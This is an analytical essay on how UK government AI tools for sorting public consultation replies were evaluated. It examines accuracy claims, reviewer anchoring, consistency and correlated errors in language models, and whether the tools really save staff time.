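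Consult may be supervised less closely in everyday use than in its evaluations, where reviewers checked every reply. DSIT says officials will always review how Consult has sorted the replies, but through a dashboard for filtering and searching them. The Scottish reviewers hoped to check only a share of replies once they had more confidence in the labels. With CAT, checking the labels is optional.

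### The published scores

| Test | Tool against people | People against people | Had people seen the tool's labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | F1 0.76 | Not measured | Yes |
| Consult, water industry (two groups of reviewers) | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 | Yes |
| Consult, disability benefits | F1 0.816 | F1 0.710 | Yes |
| CAT, 11 blind questions | F1 0.75, kappa 0.71 | See last row | No |
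| CAT, 7 live questions | F1 0.93, kappa 0.91 | See last row | Yes |
| CAT, 10 questions with a human baseline | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.52 | On one question |

Only one reviewer checked each reply in the Scottish consultation, so there was no second reviewer to compare with. The Incubator for AI instead cited an earlier evaluation on different replies, in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, slightly higher than Consult's 0.76.

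Chance explains little of the differences in the table. In the benefits evaluation, for example, the 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.01 on either side of each score. The scores are harder to interpret.

Consult's reviewers started from the tool's labels, so the F1 score compares Consult's output before and after supervision and measures how much the supervisors changed. It doesn't measure whether the corrected labels are better than those an unaided team would have produced, because nobody in these three evaluations labelled the replies without Consult. Even the "people against people" scores come from people who had seen Consult's suggestions.

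### Two editors and one draft

Suppose two editors correct separate copies of the same draft. Each edited copy will usually be closer to the draft than to the other copy, because it differs from the draft by one set of changes and from the other copy by two. We could infer little about the draft's quality from this.

If the draft has obvious mistakes, however, both editors will make the same corrections, and their copies will resemble each other more than they resemble the draft. So if a tool agrees with its reviewers more than they agree with each other, it may have made few clear mistakes, or each reviewer may have overlooked most of them.

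As an invented example of the second possibility, suppose a tool labels 100 replies and gets 81 wrong. Two reviewers check its work separately. Each notices and corrects a third of the mistakes, independently of the other.

- Tool and one reviewer: the reviewer changes 27 replies, so **73** are identical.
- Two reviewers: 19 replies were right to begin with, both reviewers correct 9 and both miss 36, so **64** are identical.

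In the benefits evaluation, the Incubator for AI reported that reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of replies, and that two reviewers gave identical labels on 65%. A very bad tool could produce almost the same figures. Under the assumptions of the example, reviewers leave the tool's labels unchanged more often than they agree with each other whenever each reviewer notices fewer than half of the tool's mistakes, no matter how many it makes.

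There is no reason to think that Consult is wrong four times out of five. Its reviewers were not just approving its output without checking it, since they took longer over long replies and over those where they made more changes. But reviewers could quite plausibly miss more than half of a tool's mistakes, as even very experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment described earlier.

The Department for Transport's own work suggests that people can also anchor on a colleague's answers. While preparing reference answers for CAT, two of its researchers separately labelled 50 replies to one question and reached a kappa of 0.77. To save time on two other questions, each researcher labelled all the replies to one and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work, and they reported agreement of 0.99. The questions were different, and each review covered only about 20 replies, but seeing a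 colleague's answers first probably contributed to such a large increase.

### A human baseline from an earlier phase

The benefits evaluation was by far the largest of the three, with 125 reviewers. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to know whether it could use Consult on a consultation about disability benefits and employment support, so the Incubator for AI tested the tool on a sample in two phases.

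In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked Consult's labels on each of 17,000 replies. Comparing the two reviewers gave the human score of 0.710. Policy experts then gave further feedback on the themes. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 replies, and comparing that reviewer with Consult gave the tool's score of 0.816.

The headline comparison is therefore between Consult's score in the second phase and people's score in the first. If the experts' feedback made the themes clearer, two reviewers working separately would also have found it easier to agree, but nobody measured their agreement after the feedback.

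A smaller test in the same evaluation suggests that the change of phase could matter a great deal. A campaign website had collected answers to three questions, such as what losing a disability benefit would mean for the person replying. The Incubator for AI tested Consult on these answers in the same two phases:

| Campaign replies | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
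| First phase, 1,000 replies per question | F1 about 0.46 and 0.42 | F1 about 0.48 |
| Second phase, 500 replies per question | F1 about 0.86 | Not measured |

In the first phase, where the comparison was like for like, Consult agreed with the reviewers slightly less than they agreed with each other, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Its score then roughly doubled. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult matches, and may surpass, the usual level of agreement between people, but the only human score available is the 0.48 from the first phase.

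Better themes may explain much of the jump, but the second phase may also have had more lenient reviewers or replies that were easier to label. Whatever the cause, the score on the campaign replies rose by about 0.4 between phases, so the change of phase could easily account for the gap of 0.106 in the main results. A fairer headline would have compared Consult's first-phase score on the main sample with the reviewers' 0.710.

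The Incubator for AI had drafted the themes before the consultation closed, so later replies might have raised different points. It did test for this after the closing date, when reviewers checked another 3,400 replies and Consult scored 0.849. The themes evidently still fitted, although these reviewers had also seen Consult's labels first.

### Agreeing with "one or both" groups

According to DSIT's press release on the water review, Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. A reader would naturally conclude that Consult was 28 percentage points ahead.

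The two figures count different things, because Consult had two chances to find a match on each reply and each group of experts had one. Incubator for AI's *Insights*, a web page that summarises its evaluations, confirms that a match means exactly the same set of themes, and that 83% is the share of replies on which at least one reviewer matched Consult. These details are enough to calculate limits for a fair comparison.

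Take 100 replies, and let *x* be the number on which Consult and both groups all gave identical labels.

1. Whenever both groups match Consult, they also match each other. The groups match each other on 55 replies, so *x* is at most 55.
2. If the groups match each other but not Consult, the reply must be one of the 17 on which Consult matches neither group. That can account for at most 17 of the 55, so *x* is at least 55 − 17 = 38.
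3. Adding Consult's matches with the first group to its matches with the second counts those *x* replies twice, so the total is 83 + *x*.

Consult's average agreement with a single group is half of that total:

average agreement = (83 + *x*) / 2

The average is 60.5% if *x* is 38 and 69% if *x* is 55, so Consult's like-for-like lead over the 55% is between 5.5 and 14 percentage points.

The Incubator for AI's summary narrows this down. It reports that reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 64% to 69% of replies. If those are the figures for the two groups, then *x* is 64 + 69 − 83 = 50, and every reply falls into one of five categories:

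| Who gave identical labels | Replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Consult and both groups | 50 |
| Consult and the first group only | 14 |
| Consult and the second group only | 19 |
| The two groups, but not Consult | 5 |
| Nobody | 12 |

Consult then agreed with one group 9 points more often than the two groups agreed with each other, and with the other group 14 points more often. We can also apply DSIT's measure to the people by counting the replies on which each group matched Consult, the other group or both. The first group did so on 50 + 14 + 5 = 69 replies and the second on 50 + 19 + 5 = 74. These are respectable scores next to Consult's 83, and far above the 55 replies on which the two groups agreed with each other.

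The remaining lead is the kind to expect, since both groups were correcting Consult's suggestions. The two groups agreed with each other on a different answer from Consult's for only 5 replies in 100. That could mean that Consult made very few clear mistakes, or that the two groups rarely caught the same ones.

The press release's notes to editors also give the F1 scores. These are comparable in one respect, because each of Consult's two scores is for a single group. The lead on this measure is smaller, at 0.05 to 0.08.

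The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, received 50,114 replies, about 96% of them through four campaigns. Its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups individually, without relying on Consult. The evaluation tested Consult on a sample of replies, so its scores don't measure how well the tool would have handled the longest and most technical evidence.

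### CAT's blind tests

Unlike the Incubator for AI, the Department for Transport also tested its tool, CAT, blind. People labelled 9,098 replies to 11 questions without seeing CAT's labels, and CAT labelled the same replies using the same list of themes. Its average F1 score was 0.75, ranging from 0.62 to 0.90 on individual questions. CAT scored 0.93 in a separate test on live consultations, in which government researchers reviewed its labels on 720 replies to seven questions and changed any they disagreed with.

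The two tests used different questions and differed in other ways, so the gap of 0.18 may not be the effect of anchoring.

For one thing, different people supplied the reference answers. On eight of the blind questions, the reference was the majority vote of three crowdworkers, hired online and trained for the task. Government researchers labelled the other three questions. In these blind tests, CAT's F1 score averages about 0.72 on the crowdworkers' questions and 0.82 on the researchers'. Comparing only the tests labelled by government researchers leaves a gap of about 0.11.

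The themes also differed in origin, since people wrote those used in the blind test, while CAT drafted those used in the live test and officials then edited them. Categories that a tool drafted may well be easier for it to apply. The live questions may also have been easier. Anchoring probably explains some of the gap, but these tests cannot show how much.

The direction of the corrections is another clue. In the blind test, CAT mostly erred by assigning themes that people had not. It found 90% of the themes people had assigned, but only 71% of its own labels matched theirs. Where reviewers saw the labels first, they mostly corrected the opposite mistake, a missing theme. CAT's live reviewers added slightly more labels than they removed, and Consult's benefits reviewers added 19,047 and removed only 6,498. A surplus theme is already ticked, so a reviewer who is unsure can just leave it. Part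 of the surplus in the blind test came from the voting rule, which did not count a theme that only one crowdworker noticed. But CAT also tended to assign too many themes on the three questions that researchers had labelled.

An annex to the evaluation compares CAT's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other on the same ten questions. The average kappa was 0.56 for CAT and 0.52 for people, but those averages hide very different results:

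| Questions | People who supplied the labels | Had they seen CAT's labels? | People against people (kappa) | CAT against people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight survey questions, about 950 to 1,200 replies each | Crowdworkers | No | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| One question on transport strategy, 50 replies | Government researchers | No | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| One question to residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, 50 replies | Government researchers | Yes | 0.75 | 0.92 |

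The crowdworker results are the best evidence for either tool. Everyone had the same replies and themes, nobody saw CAT's labels, and CAT scored higher on all eight questions, by 0.02 to 0.05. It agreed with individual crowdworkers at least as well as they agreed with each other.

Crowdworkers do not normally analyse consultations, though, and they agreed with each other much less than the researchers did. On the one blind question with a professional baseline, CAT did much worse than the researchers, disagreeing with them on 11% of decisions while they disagreed with each other on 3%. On the Kharkiv question, where the researchers were correcting CAT's labels, CAT did much better than they did. Fifty replies are too few to settle anything, and the questions differed, but the claim that CAT is "comparable to human experts" relies heavily on these two conflicting results.

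The department also used the blind questions during development to check whether changes improved CAT. It acknowledges that this may have fitted the tool to those questions. So the score of 0.75 could be somewhat higher than CAT would achieve on new questions.

### Missing themes and changed rankings

A tool cannot label a reply with a theme that is not on the list, so mistakes in the first stage carry over into the second. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which a language model labelled replies using themes it had found itself. Its best F1 score was 0.45 when compared with the labels of people who had used their own themes. CAT's blind labelling test gave the tool a list of themes that people had written, so the test did not cover the whole process.

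When the department tested the first stage blind, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had listed, or 75%. Another language model, also imperfect, decided which themes matched. On live consultations, where officials edited CAT's draft list, the draft already contained 90% of the themes on the final list. In two of the four live exercises, they added no main themes. The department had upgraded its models by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Officials who start with a plausible list may also be less likely to think of what is missing.

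Consult had a related problem in Scotland. Both the tool and its reviewers could label a reply "Other" if it raised a point not on the list of themes. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. About a third of the times reviewers added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given", so the tool had treated people who gave an unlisted reason as if they had given none. Reviewers also sometimes used "Other" for different purposes, such as marking a negative reply, or because they had overlooked a theme on the list.

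The reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were lost when the software condensed it. For the benefits consultation, officials chose the themes from the long list, and reviewers found that only 4.5% of replies fitted none of them. The consultations differed, but this is some evidence that people can improve the result by supervising the choice of themes.

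The Incubator for AI argues that small labelling mistakes matter little, because officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. The results mostly support this. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers' corrections moved the common themes an average of half a place in the rankings, and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places.

A shift of half a place in the ranking can still matter at the top. On one Scottish question, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 replies, and theme B second, with 277. After the corrections, B came first with 329 and A had 250. The Incubator for AI reported that the top three themes were unchanged, which is true if their order is ignored. An official who relied on Consult's uncorrected figures would have named A as the public's main concern instead of B.

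CAT gives a range for how common each theme is, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the labelled replies. The range shows how much the figure might vary if different people had replied, but it does not account for wrong labels. If CAT assigns a theme too freely, every sample will exaggerate how common it is, and the range will be narrow but too high.

### From pilots to wider use

The evaluations show that people who review the tools' labels accept most of them, and that correcting the rest seldom changes the overall results much. In blind tests, CAT's labels agreed with crowdworkers' labels about as well as crowdworkers' labels agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the tools are useful, and a reasonable basis for using them while testing continues. It is not enough to support DSIT's claim that Consult is at least as accurate and reliable as people. It also cannot show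 that Consult "takes away the bias", because that would require knowing how biased officials are without it.

Both teams deserve credit for reporting their methods in detail, including results unfavourable to the tools. Nearly every problem described above is visible only because they did. The Department for Transport warns that "ground truth is slippery" in this kind of analysis, and the Incubator for AI published campaign results it could have left out. The official descriptions also differ in how much they claim for the tools. DSIT's *Consult*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, says only that the tool gives "an initial indication of the themes".

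Press coverage has tended to repeat the main claims. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) repeated DSIT's statement that an F1 score of 0.76 is "widely considered 'good'" and its promise of more evaluation before a wider rollout. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* overstates the department's finding. The department saw no systematic bias in a limited test but could not rule it out. AI News' *AI tool speeds up government feedback, experts urge caution* indicated some dissent. Members of the public who discussed Consult in sessions run with the charity Nesta were largely supportive.

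The Department for Transport has since put CAT into regular use, according to Horton's *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (April 2026). Consult is still officially in testing, but its use is growing. Incubator for AI's *Building better government* reported 26 live consultations, and Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* reports 38, across ten departments. By July 2026 demand exceeded capacity, and the government had opened a waiting list on the tool's registration page, *Consult* (2026). It plans to offer the tool to every central government department from 2027, subject to further testing.

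## Does consistency count in the algorithm's favour?

The official who praised Consult for making analysis "more consistent" described a real advantage. Two people with the same claim, illness or criminal record should get the same answer, whoever handles their case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make this argument in the book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case and think organisations pay far too little attention to it.

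Their best-known example comes from an insurance company where underwriters, the staff who set premiums, separately priced cover for the same five invented customers. The median difference between two underwriters was 55%, about five times what most of the underwriters and their executives had expected. If two premiums average £10,000, a 55% difference means one underwriter quotes £7,250 and the other £12,750.

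Kahneman and his co-authors call this kind of exercise a "noise audit". In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes another at an investment firm, where two analysts' valuations of the same company differed by 44% on average. An audit can be done even when nobody knows the right answer.

Public decisions vary too. An extract from the book in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) cites a study of US asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The same person's judgments can also vary. When software developers estimated the same task on two separate days, their figures differed by 71% on average. According to Behavioral Scientist, when pathologists graded the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their grades was only 0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

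An algorithm's judgments don't vary with mood, or with whether a harsh or lenient person handles the case. Sibony says it will give the same judgments "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". He accepts that it may also introduce bias, but he would fix the bias and keep the algorithm.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

How much consistency is worth depends on a formula at the centre of the book:

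mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Kahneman told Thought Economics that the two contribute to error "on the same basis". A very consistent method can therefore be more accurate than a less biased one.

Suppose a council estimates the cost of repairs to its houses, and we measure errors in hundreds of pounds. Its staff overestimate by 2 on average, with noise of 6. An algorithm overestimates every repair by exactly 5.

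- Staff, one repair: 2² + 6² = **40**
- Algorithm, one repair: 5² + 0² = **25**

The algorithm wins. Taking square roots, its typical error is £500, compared with about £630 for the staff. But if the council needs the average cost of 100 repairs, and the staff's errors are independent, their overestimates and underestimates largely cancel:

- Staff, average of 100 repairs: 2² + 6²/100 = **4.36**
- Algorithm, average of 100 repairs: 5² = **25**

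The staff's average is now typically wrong by about £210 and the algorithm's by £500. In a budget for all 100 repairs, those errors add up to £21,000 and £50,000. The staff's average becomes more accurate than the algorithm's with two repairs, when the staff's figure falls to 4 + 36/2 = 22.

This works only if the errors are independent. If one employee estimates all 100 repairs and tends to guess high, averaging doesn't remove that tendency. Suppose 16 of the 36 comes from differences between employees in how high they usually guess. The error for a single employee's average is then typically 4 + 16 + 20/100 = 20.2, barely better than the algorithm's.

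The example also favours the algorithm by assuming that it makes the same error on every repair. A real one might overestimate roofs by 11 and underestimate plumbing by 1. If the two kinds of repair are equally common, its average error is still 5, but its mean squared error is (121 + 1)/2 = 61, which is worse than the staff's 40. It would still get a perfect score on a test that ran the same repairs twice, because such a test detects only one source of noise in the formula.

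So consistency matters most in decisions about individuals. A person wrongly refused asylum gains nothing when another judge wrongly admits someone else. Consistency matters less when the output is a total, a share or a ranking, as it mostly is with the two UK consultation tools. If a tool applies one theme too freely, collecting more replies will not correct that theme's share, and the theme may overtake others in the ranking. If it exaggerates every theme by the same proportion, the shares will be wrong but the ranking will still be right.

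The formula also needs a true value to measure errors against. A repair estimate can be compared with the final cost, but there may be no true value for how severe a criminal sentence should be.

### One algorithm, many decision-makers

When many organisations use the same algorithm, which researchers call "algorithmic monoculture", they also share its mistakes. The shops that shared a personality test, for example, kept rejecting the same student.

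Employers can lose too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two firms can each be right to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still end up with worse staff between them. In an invented example of this, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. A recruiter ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. The algorithm does the same but is correct 53% of the time. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

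| Expected value of this firm's hire | Other firm uses its own recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own recruiter | 1.271 | 1.262 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.295 | 1.265 |

Each firm makes a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets a hire worth 1.265, compared with 1.271 when they used separate recruiters. With a shared ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, and it has no independent assessment to correct the ranking if it is wrong. The loss is only about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than about 54% of the time. The result shows that a more accurate algorithm doesn't always improve decisions overall, but it is a weak objection to an algorithm that is much more accurate.

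Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what happens to the people being judged. They use "outcome homogenization" for the tendency of the same people to get a bad outcome from every decision-maker, and measure it as a ratio:

homogenization = share of people failed by everyone / share expected if failures were independent

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, both would wrongly refuse the same 4%. If both wrongly refuse 12% instead, the ratio of actual to expected shared errors is 3.

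The researchers trained sets of models on credit and census data, giving the models in each set either the same examples or different examples from the same source. Sharing examples generally raised the ratio but hardly changed the models' error rates, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. Results were mixed when models shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In the image experiments, models built from scratch produced more homogeneous outcomes than those built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

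The main reply to these worries is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* by Hedden and Raghavan (2026). (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many algorithms the employers use. A candidate whom one firm ranks second may be first on the same list once the top candidate has been hired. Monoculture changes who misses out, which could help or harm disadvantaged groups. A single algorithm may also be easier to inspect and correct than dozens of different ones.

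This argument is convincing for jobs, where the number of places is roughly fixed. It is less convincing for loans, benefits or diagnoses, where approving one person does not take a place from another. If every lender uses the same algorithm and cutoff score, a creditworthy person whom the algorithm underrates gets no loan at all, whereas lenders using different algorithms would give that person several chances.

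Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. The first is that separate algorithms can bring more information into a market, and the second is that they can find, by chance, good candidates whom a single algorithm would keep missing. In their hiring simulations, one algorithm that averaged many independent scores produced the best results, but they doubt whether building one is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that the overall loss in the hiring markets it models is not severe.

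### How often language models make the same mistake

Organisations might hope to avoid monoculture by buying from different suppliers. Recent measurements suggest that this helps less than one would expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies.

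The researchers also had 20 models score real CVs and simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. Even when every firm used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the gap can count as error. In a separate simulation with a fixed number of jobs, successful applicants were more likely to get an employer they preferred when all firms used one model, because the candidates it favoured had more offers to choose from.

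Later models still get the same questions wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

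People share errors too, since they have similar training and prejudices, so the comparison with unaided people depends on who shares more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions:

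independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent opinions, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent opinions, while panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. The human figure is an estimate from pooled answers, and the reference answer was the majority view of the same pool of people, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the two studies' results agree in direction, and replacing many separate human judges with a few language models probably makes errors more alike.

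### Whether language models are consistent at all

The case for consistency depends on the algorithm giving the same answer twice. A fixed scoring formula does, but a language model may not, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. In the study mentioned earlier, two ChatGPT runs matched on 97% of labels. At that rate, relabelling a consultation of 100,000 replies, with one label each, would change about 3,000 labels.

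Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much differences between a model's answers to the same question contribute to error. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 freely downloadable models, all small by current standards, to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. In the median model, about 91% of the variation in error came from mistakes the model tended to repeat when given the same question again, and about 9% came from differences between its answers.

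These models were therefore fairly consistent, but mostly in repeating their mistakes. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the model's errors on each question had not tended in one direction, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%. CAT's majority vote between models should likewise remove some random variation, but it cannot correct a misreading that the models share.

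Changing the instructions can change the results more than running the same instructions again. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave some of their models two versions of the prompt, and the revised version reduced the average error by 0.2 orders of magnitude. That is like turning an estimate 100 times too high into one 63 times too high. Kohli's panel was steadier. Its accuracy stayed between 71.8% and 72.9% when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or allowed more randomness, but fell to 69.2% when the models had to reason step by step. Similar accuracy does not prove that individual answers stayed the same, since new mistakes can replace old ones.

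The order of options can also sway a model. In a separate test where Kohli's nine models chose the better of two answers, all nine tended to favour whichever came first, although the instructions warned against this. An organisation that has a model compare two job applicants should run each comparison in both orders and send the pair to a person if the winner changes.

Updates are another source of inconsistency, and a supplier may make them without the organisation asking. Suppose the old and new versions both answer 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly. They could make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 20% of cases. One applicant in five would then get a different answer depending on whether the case was decided before or after the update. The published accuracy would still be 90%, so to detect the change the organisation has to run both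 versions on the same old cases and compare the answers one by one.

Even a model that passes all these tests may treat similar people differently. Real cases are rarely identical, and two people can make the same point in very different words. Fairness requires the same answer for both, but a test that repeats identical text can't show whether they would get it. Evaluators could have people reword a sample of cases without changing the facts, then count how many decisions change.

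### What supervisors do to consistency

People's judgments vary, so letting them overrule an algorithm can bring noise back. The Dane County judge departed from about a quarter of the formula's recommendations. If a second judge independently overruled a quarter as well, the two would reach different decisions in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of cases, despite receiving the same recommendations. If both overruled the same quarter, they would never differ. Real supervisors will disagree at a rate somewhere in between, because some of the formula's mistakes are obvious to everyone.

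Some new noise can be worthwhile. Suppose the council's staff estimate each repair themselves, then look at the algorithm's figure and choose the midpoint. The bias becomes (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, and the noise falls from 6 to 3.

| | Mean squared error, one repair | Mean squared error, average of 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 40 | 4.36 |
| Algorithm alone | 25 | 25 |
| Midpoint of the two | 21.25 | 12.34 |

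For a single repair, the midpoint is better than either method alone, although it is less consistent than the algorithm. If the staff give their own estimates more than two-thirds of the weight, the error on a single repair rises above the algorithm's 25. For the budget, the midpoint is much worse than the unaided staff. The same supervised algorithm can therefore suit decisions about individual cases but not statistics about them.

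This benefit depends on staff forming their own view first and keeping it. In the heart-sound experiment, some people who answered first still abandoned a right answer when they saw the algorithm's.

Evidence from real supervisors is limited. The cardiologists who read heart scans with AI help became more consistent, but Consult's reviewers often gave different sets of labels even when they started from the same suggestions. Higher consistency can also be a bad sign, because supervisors who approve everything without reading it will agree perfectly.

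### Disagreement worth keeping

All this assumes that variation between people is unwanted. Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise because variation is sometimes harmless or even desirable. If two doctors give a patient incompatible diagnoses, at least one is wrong, but two readers may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently and both be right.

Kohli's data came from a project in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences. In a sample that deliberately included ambiguous pairs, at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of 1,000 pairs. Kohli cites research showing that such disagreement follows patterns. The models were still scored against the majority label, so an interpretation shared by 40 people counted as a mistake.

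The same thing can happen in a consultation. Suppose 100 people write some version of "fix the potholes before you build cycle lanes", and 60% of competent readers would label this as opposition to cycle lanes. If different officials read the replies, they will record about 60 objections. A perfectly consistent algorithm will record either 100 or none. None of these totals is clearly correct, but the officials' total reflects the ambiguity. A minister who sees 100 objections will think the public's view is clearer than it is.

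This kind of variation is harder to defend when it decides what happens to a person. One judge may care more about deterrence and another about rehabilitation, and both views are reasonable, but a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. People can still argue in public about what the sentencing rules should be, and courts can then apply those rules evenly. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that rules can be too strict, because they can discard information that an individual judge has noticed, and because people who make decisions need some sense that their judgment matters.

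Giving people the same case twice, some weeks apart, is one way to distinguish reasonable disagreement from noise. The pathologists' changes to their own grades were probably noise. If people who disagree stick to their answers and can explain them to each other, the organisation's guidelines may not settle the question, and it could clarify them or report both readings.

Looking for disagreement between language models is a poor substitute for this exercise. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed on a sentence pair, their answer still differed from the human majority's 9% of the time. An official who checked only the cases where the models disagreed would miss these.

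## Is time saved once checking is counted?

Checking for replies that a tool has misread takes staff time, which reduces the saving. According to DSIT's press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to the review of the water industry in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

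If the experts had checked all 50,000 replies in their 22 hours, they would have spent about 1.6 seconds on each. Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per reply in the Incubator for AI's Scottish evaluation and 19 seconds in its benefits evaluation. At those speeds, the experts could have checked between 3,400 and 4,200 replies in 22 hours, or 7% to 8% of the total.

Even that is probably too many, because total hours depend on the mean time per check, and a few slow checks can raise the mean well above the median. In the benefits evaluation, the Incubator for AI found that 22% of checks took a minute or more. If those averaged two minutes, the fastest half averaged 10 seconds and the rest averaged 35 seconds, the median could still be 19 seconds, but the mean would be 41. At that rate, 22 hours would cover only about 1,900 replies.

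A "reply" here is a whole questionnaire, which may contain many answers. The Independent Water Commission received 14,756 answers to one question, about who should decide the priorities for the water system. Checking them all at 19 seconds each would take 78 hours.

The experts must therefore have checked a sample, unless the 22 hours were per person and there were very many people. The Independent Water Commission's account of its methods supports this, since it describes comparing the tool with human reviewers on a sample of replies. The 22 hours also exclude the time policy experts spent reading the long submissions themselves. Nobody has published a figure for that time or for how long the sorting would have taken without Consult, so the saving on the water review is unknown, though it was probably large.

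On these figures, people's time is now the main expense. DSIT values 75,000 days of analysis at £20 million, or about £36 an hour for a 7.4-hour working day. At that rate, the 22 hours of checking cost about £800, more than three times as much as running the software, so cheaper software would hardly change the total.

### How long unaided people take

The only published timing of people labelling replies without Consult comes from an early test described in the government's register of algorithms. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 replies. According to the register entry, *Consult*, the tool took three minutes and the advisers took six hours, making the tool "over 120 times quicker". It was also 400 times cheaper, according to the entry.

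Neither comparison includes time for checking. Reviewing all 600 of the tool's answers at 19 seconds each would have added 3.2 hours, and the tool would then have been a little under twice as quick.

The saving could be smaller still, because the entry does not make clear whether the two advisers took six hours each or six hours between them. Unaided labelling took 36 seconds per reply if they took six hours each, and 18 seconds if they took six hours between them. Checking every reply at 19 seconds would therefore save either about half of the labelling time or none of it. The advisers also had to judge whether each reply was relevant and whether it supported the proposal, so labelling themes alone would have been faster. On the other hand, they labelled different replies from those in the later evaluations, and theirs may have been shorter or simpler.

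Choosing the themes takes time as well. The Scottish officials told the Incubator for AI that they had not expected it to take so long, and that each round of revisions was as hard as the last. They felt the list had to be perfect because they could not change it after signing it off. The evaluation concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations, but did not report how many hours the officials spent choosing themes. Officials working by hand also have to agree a list of themes, so only the difference in time between the two processes should count against the tool.

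### CAT's savings

The main check in CAT is officials' review of the themes against a sample of replies. Officials told the Department for Transport that this took an average of 160 minutes for every 100 replies they read, with individual estimates ranging from 45 minutes to five hours. The average is 96 seconds per reply, much longer than a Consult check, partly because officials often wanted to discuss a theme with a colleague before changing it.

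But the sample that needs checking hardly grows with the number of replies. Reviewing the 120 replies in the department's worked example would take a little over three hours, and a consultation with 50,000 replies would need about the same size of sample as one with 5,000. Most of the time CAT saves on large consultations comes from this.

The department estimates that CAT has saved roughly 15,000 hours and £0.5 million on 200,000 replies. That is 4.5 minutes per reply, although the replies averaged only about 40 words. Consult's early test may have taken 36 seconds per reply. At that rate, people would have labelled all 200,000 in 2,000 hours. The department's estimate may include other work, such as drafting themes and having a second person check the labels, but the department does not give a breakdown.

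The estimate also assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every reply rigorously. The department acknowledges that officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the replies to very large consultations. If they would have read 10,000 replies out of 100,000, CAT has saved only the time needed for those 10,000. Its analysis of the other 90,000 is a benefit, but it doesn't save time because officials would not have read them.

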